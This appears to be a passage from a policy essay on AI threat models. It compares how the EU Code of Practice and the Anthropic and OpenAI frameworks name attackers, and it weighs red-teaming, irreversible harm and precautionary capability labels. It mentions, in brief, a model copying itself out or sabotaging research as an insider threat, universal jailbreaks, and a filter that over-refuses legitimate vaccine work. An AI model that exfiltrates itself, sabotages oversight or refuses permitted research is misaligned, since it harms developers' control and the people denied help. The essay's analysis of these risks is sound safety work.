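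Better design can also make caution take less effort. The same critic answered Coral's demand that every exposed part be robust with the example of Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines. An attacker who takes over one machine doesn't automatically get into the others, so most of the effort can go into the small program that keeps them apart. This saves effort only if the separation is real. OpenAI had also separated its agents from one another, but the separation was incomplete because they all shared a software library.

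### When one loss is too many

The payment companies' method assumes they will survive their losses. Suppose one company loses $1 million to fraud every year. Another has no ordinary fraud but a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a breach that would cost $500 million. The second company's expected loss is only $500,000 a year. But if it has $100 million in reserve, a breach would bankrupt it, and it could not make up the loss in later years. Its chance of suffering a breach within 50 years is about 5 per cent.

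This argument is stronger for a disaster that affects everyone. When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors and customers survive, and other companies can learn from its mistakes. After an engineered epidemic or the loss of control over a powerful AI system, there may be no comparable chance to recover.

Reversibility is also one of the criteria in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which reserves its closest tracking for capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and existing tools must not already make it possible. The company can handle other dangers by watching what happens and correcting its mistakes.

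An irreversible danger deserves more weight, but developers still need to estimate its probability. Excessive caution can do irreversible harm too. If a filter delays a vaccine by refusing to help the biologists developing it, people may die in the meantime. The same filter might also prevent an epidemic, so a developer has to compare two uncertain losses of life, and assuming the worst about only one of them would bias the comparison.

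### Harm without an attacker

A focus on attackers can also direct money away from protecting people who use a model as intended. If the earlier chatbot, which receives 10 million requests a day, gives dangerously wrong medical advice in response to one in 100,000 of them, it gives about 100 dangerous answers a day, as many as the malicious requests it receives. A filter designed to detect attacks will miss all of these answers, because neither the questions nor the answers look hostile.

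Company safety frameworks mostly leave this kind of harm to other policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets European and Californian law, covers severe risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. If wrong doses killed 60 people in 60 unconnected cases, no single incident would come near that figure. Anthropic likewise says its scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks, and that its usage policy and research on social effects address other concerns. This division is reasonable if those other efforts receive enough money and attention, but the frameworks alone give a poor idea of who is most likely to be harmed.

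Red teams can test for harm that occurs without an attacker, if their organisers want them to. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes a threat model in which testers may imitate an ordinary user instead of an attacker. In one case study, the testers examined how a chatbot responded to a user in distress. They used no tricks, because the risk was that the chatbot might say something harmful to someone asking for help.

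### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Schneier uses the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, applied the term to AI after surveying company exercises and the research literature. They found significant uncertainty about what red-teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a "panacea for every possible risk" based on vague public definitions verges on security theatre.

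Microsoft's red team acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red-teaming and responded by describing its experience testing more than 100 products. The team tries to imitate real attacks on whole systems, which goes beyond running standard tests on a model. Its account addresses the complaint that nobody knows what red-teamers do, at least for one company. The account is weaker evidence that red-teaming makes products safer, because the team is describing its own work and has no comparable group of untested products.

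*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* concedes more to the critics. It describes red-teaming as a critical-thinking exercise about whether a proposed solution suits a problem, and as only a small part of the tools AI safety needs. A red team working this way could ask whether a hospital should use a chatbot at all, a question it couldn't answer by collecting jailbreaks.

A red-teaming exercise is theatre if no result could change a decision, even if the attackers are excellent. A developer could announce beforehand which findings would delay a release, so that everyone could check whether it kept its word. Some testing does have consequences. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

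### Which attackers do the rules name?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It doesn't specify the adversary, so a developer could satisfy the wording with tests against amateurs or against a foreign intelligence service.

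The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, is more specific. Developers who sign it must state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The code also treats a model that copies itself out of the company or sabotages its work as a kind of insider threat.

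| Document | Private outsiders | States | Insiders | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Named | Only if the developer expects them | Named | Named as an insider threat |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Individuals, small teams and well-funded groups | Named at the highest threshold | Named at the highest threshold, up to the chief executive | Named |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Novices, experts and small organisations | Not named | Named | Named under loss of control |

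Anthropic's entries come from a policy that pairs each danger with an imagined opponent. For CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the opponents are individuals and small teams. For CB-2, the opponent is a group with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. At the highest threshold, where AI could automate AI research, no user, even one backed by a leading state, should gain significant help in causing a catastrophe.

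But the strictest of these requirements are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic said that making models robust against misuse by states would probably be "difficult or impossible" to do alone. Its own plan for the highest threshold includes research on defending against the best-resourced attackers, but no commitment to have a working defence.

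There is a similar gap for insiders. The security standard in the March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was meant to stop attackers without state backing from stealing a model's weights. It excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Two months later, Anthropic excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. It gave three reasons. First, where the danger came from automated AI research, the main threat was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally doesn't depend on stolen weights. Second, the biological threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to give them that access than a theft was. Third, few employees were capable of stealing the weights.

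An employee is unlikely to steal the weights because few employees could. If ten people each had a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of a theft would be about 1 per cent a year, and a universal jailbreak is probably much more likely. But comparing probabilities leaves out how long the harm would last. Anthropic can repair its filters after a jailbreak, while a single employee who published the weights would give everyone permanent access. Anthropic's current policy recommends, but does not require, protection against insiders with the highest level of access, and only at its top threshold.

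OpenAI's documents describe attackers mostly by what a model would let them do. Its biological threshold concerns novices who could create known threats, and the *Preparedness Framework* links this to terrorism by non-state groups. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch wanted the company to say which attackers it plans to withstand and which it doesn't. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists measures against insiders, including staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity, but it doesn't mention theft of model weights by foreign governments. It is a public summary of a longer document, so OpenAI may have mentioned this elsewhere.

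Leaving states out of a threat model can be sensible. A nuclear operator doesn't have to defend its plant against a foreign army because its own government will. An AI company that omits foreign intelligence services is also relying on somebody else to stop them, and readers need to know who that is. Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. It suggests that developers under such a regime would not need to defend their weights against one another and could concentrate on attackers outside it.

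### Classifying a model as dangerous by default

Companies also make worst-case assumptions about their own models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. It adds that the company has classified models as crossing a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it couldn't rule out that they had. SC Media reports that OpenAI decided to treat all its future models as though they could reach "High" cyber capability. This avoids mistakes about individual models, but the label no longer distinguishes the more dangerous ones.

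A precautionary label disrupts development most at the "Critical" level, where OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. The finding was preliminary, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused only the activities that fell short of its new security requirements. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

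OpenAI made the Critical classification on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The alarm was therefore justified by OpenAI's own standard, and acting on it early gave staff more than three weeks to improve security. One correct alarm isn't enough to estimate how often such alarms will be false. That would require companies to publish the cases in which further testing cleared a model, along with the losses from each delay.

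Anthropic worries that a careful developer could leave everyone worse off by pausing while its competitors continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one might lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore promises to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead or, if its competitors have all shown strong safety measures, until its own measures match theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

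The danger is real, but every developer can use the same argument to keep going, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. OpenAI's experience is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. It paused training on its own in August, and in November it said its new requirements were still slowing its releases. A leading company can evidently withstand delays of a few weeks, though a year's delay might affect its position very differently.
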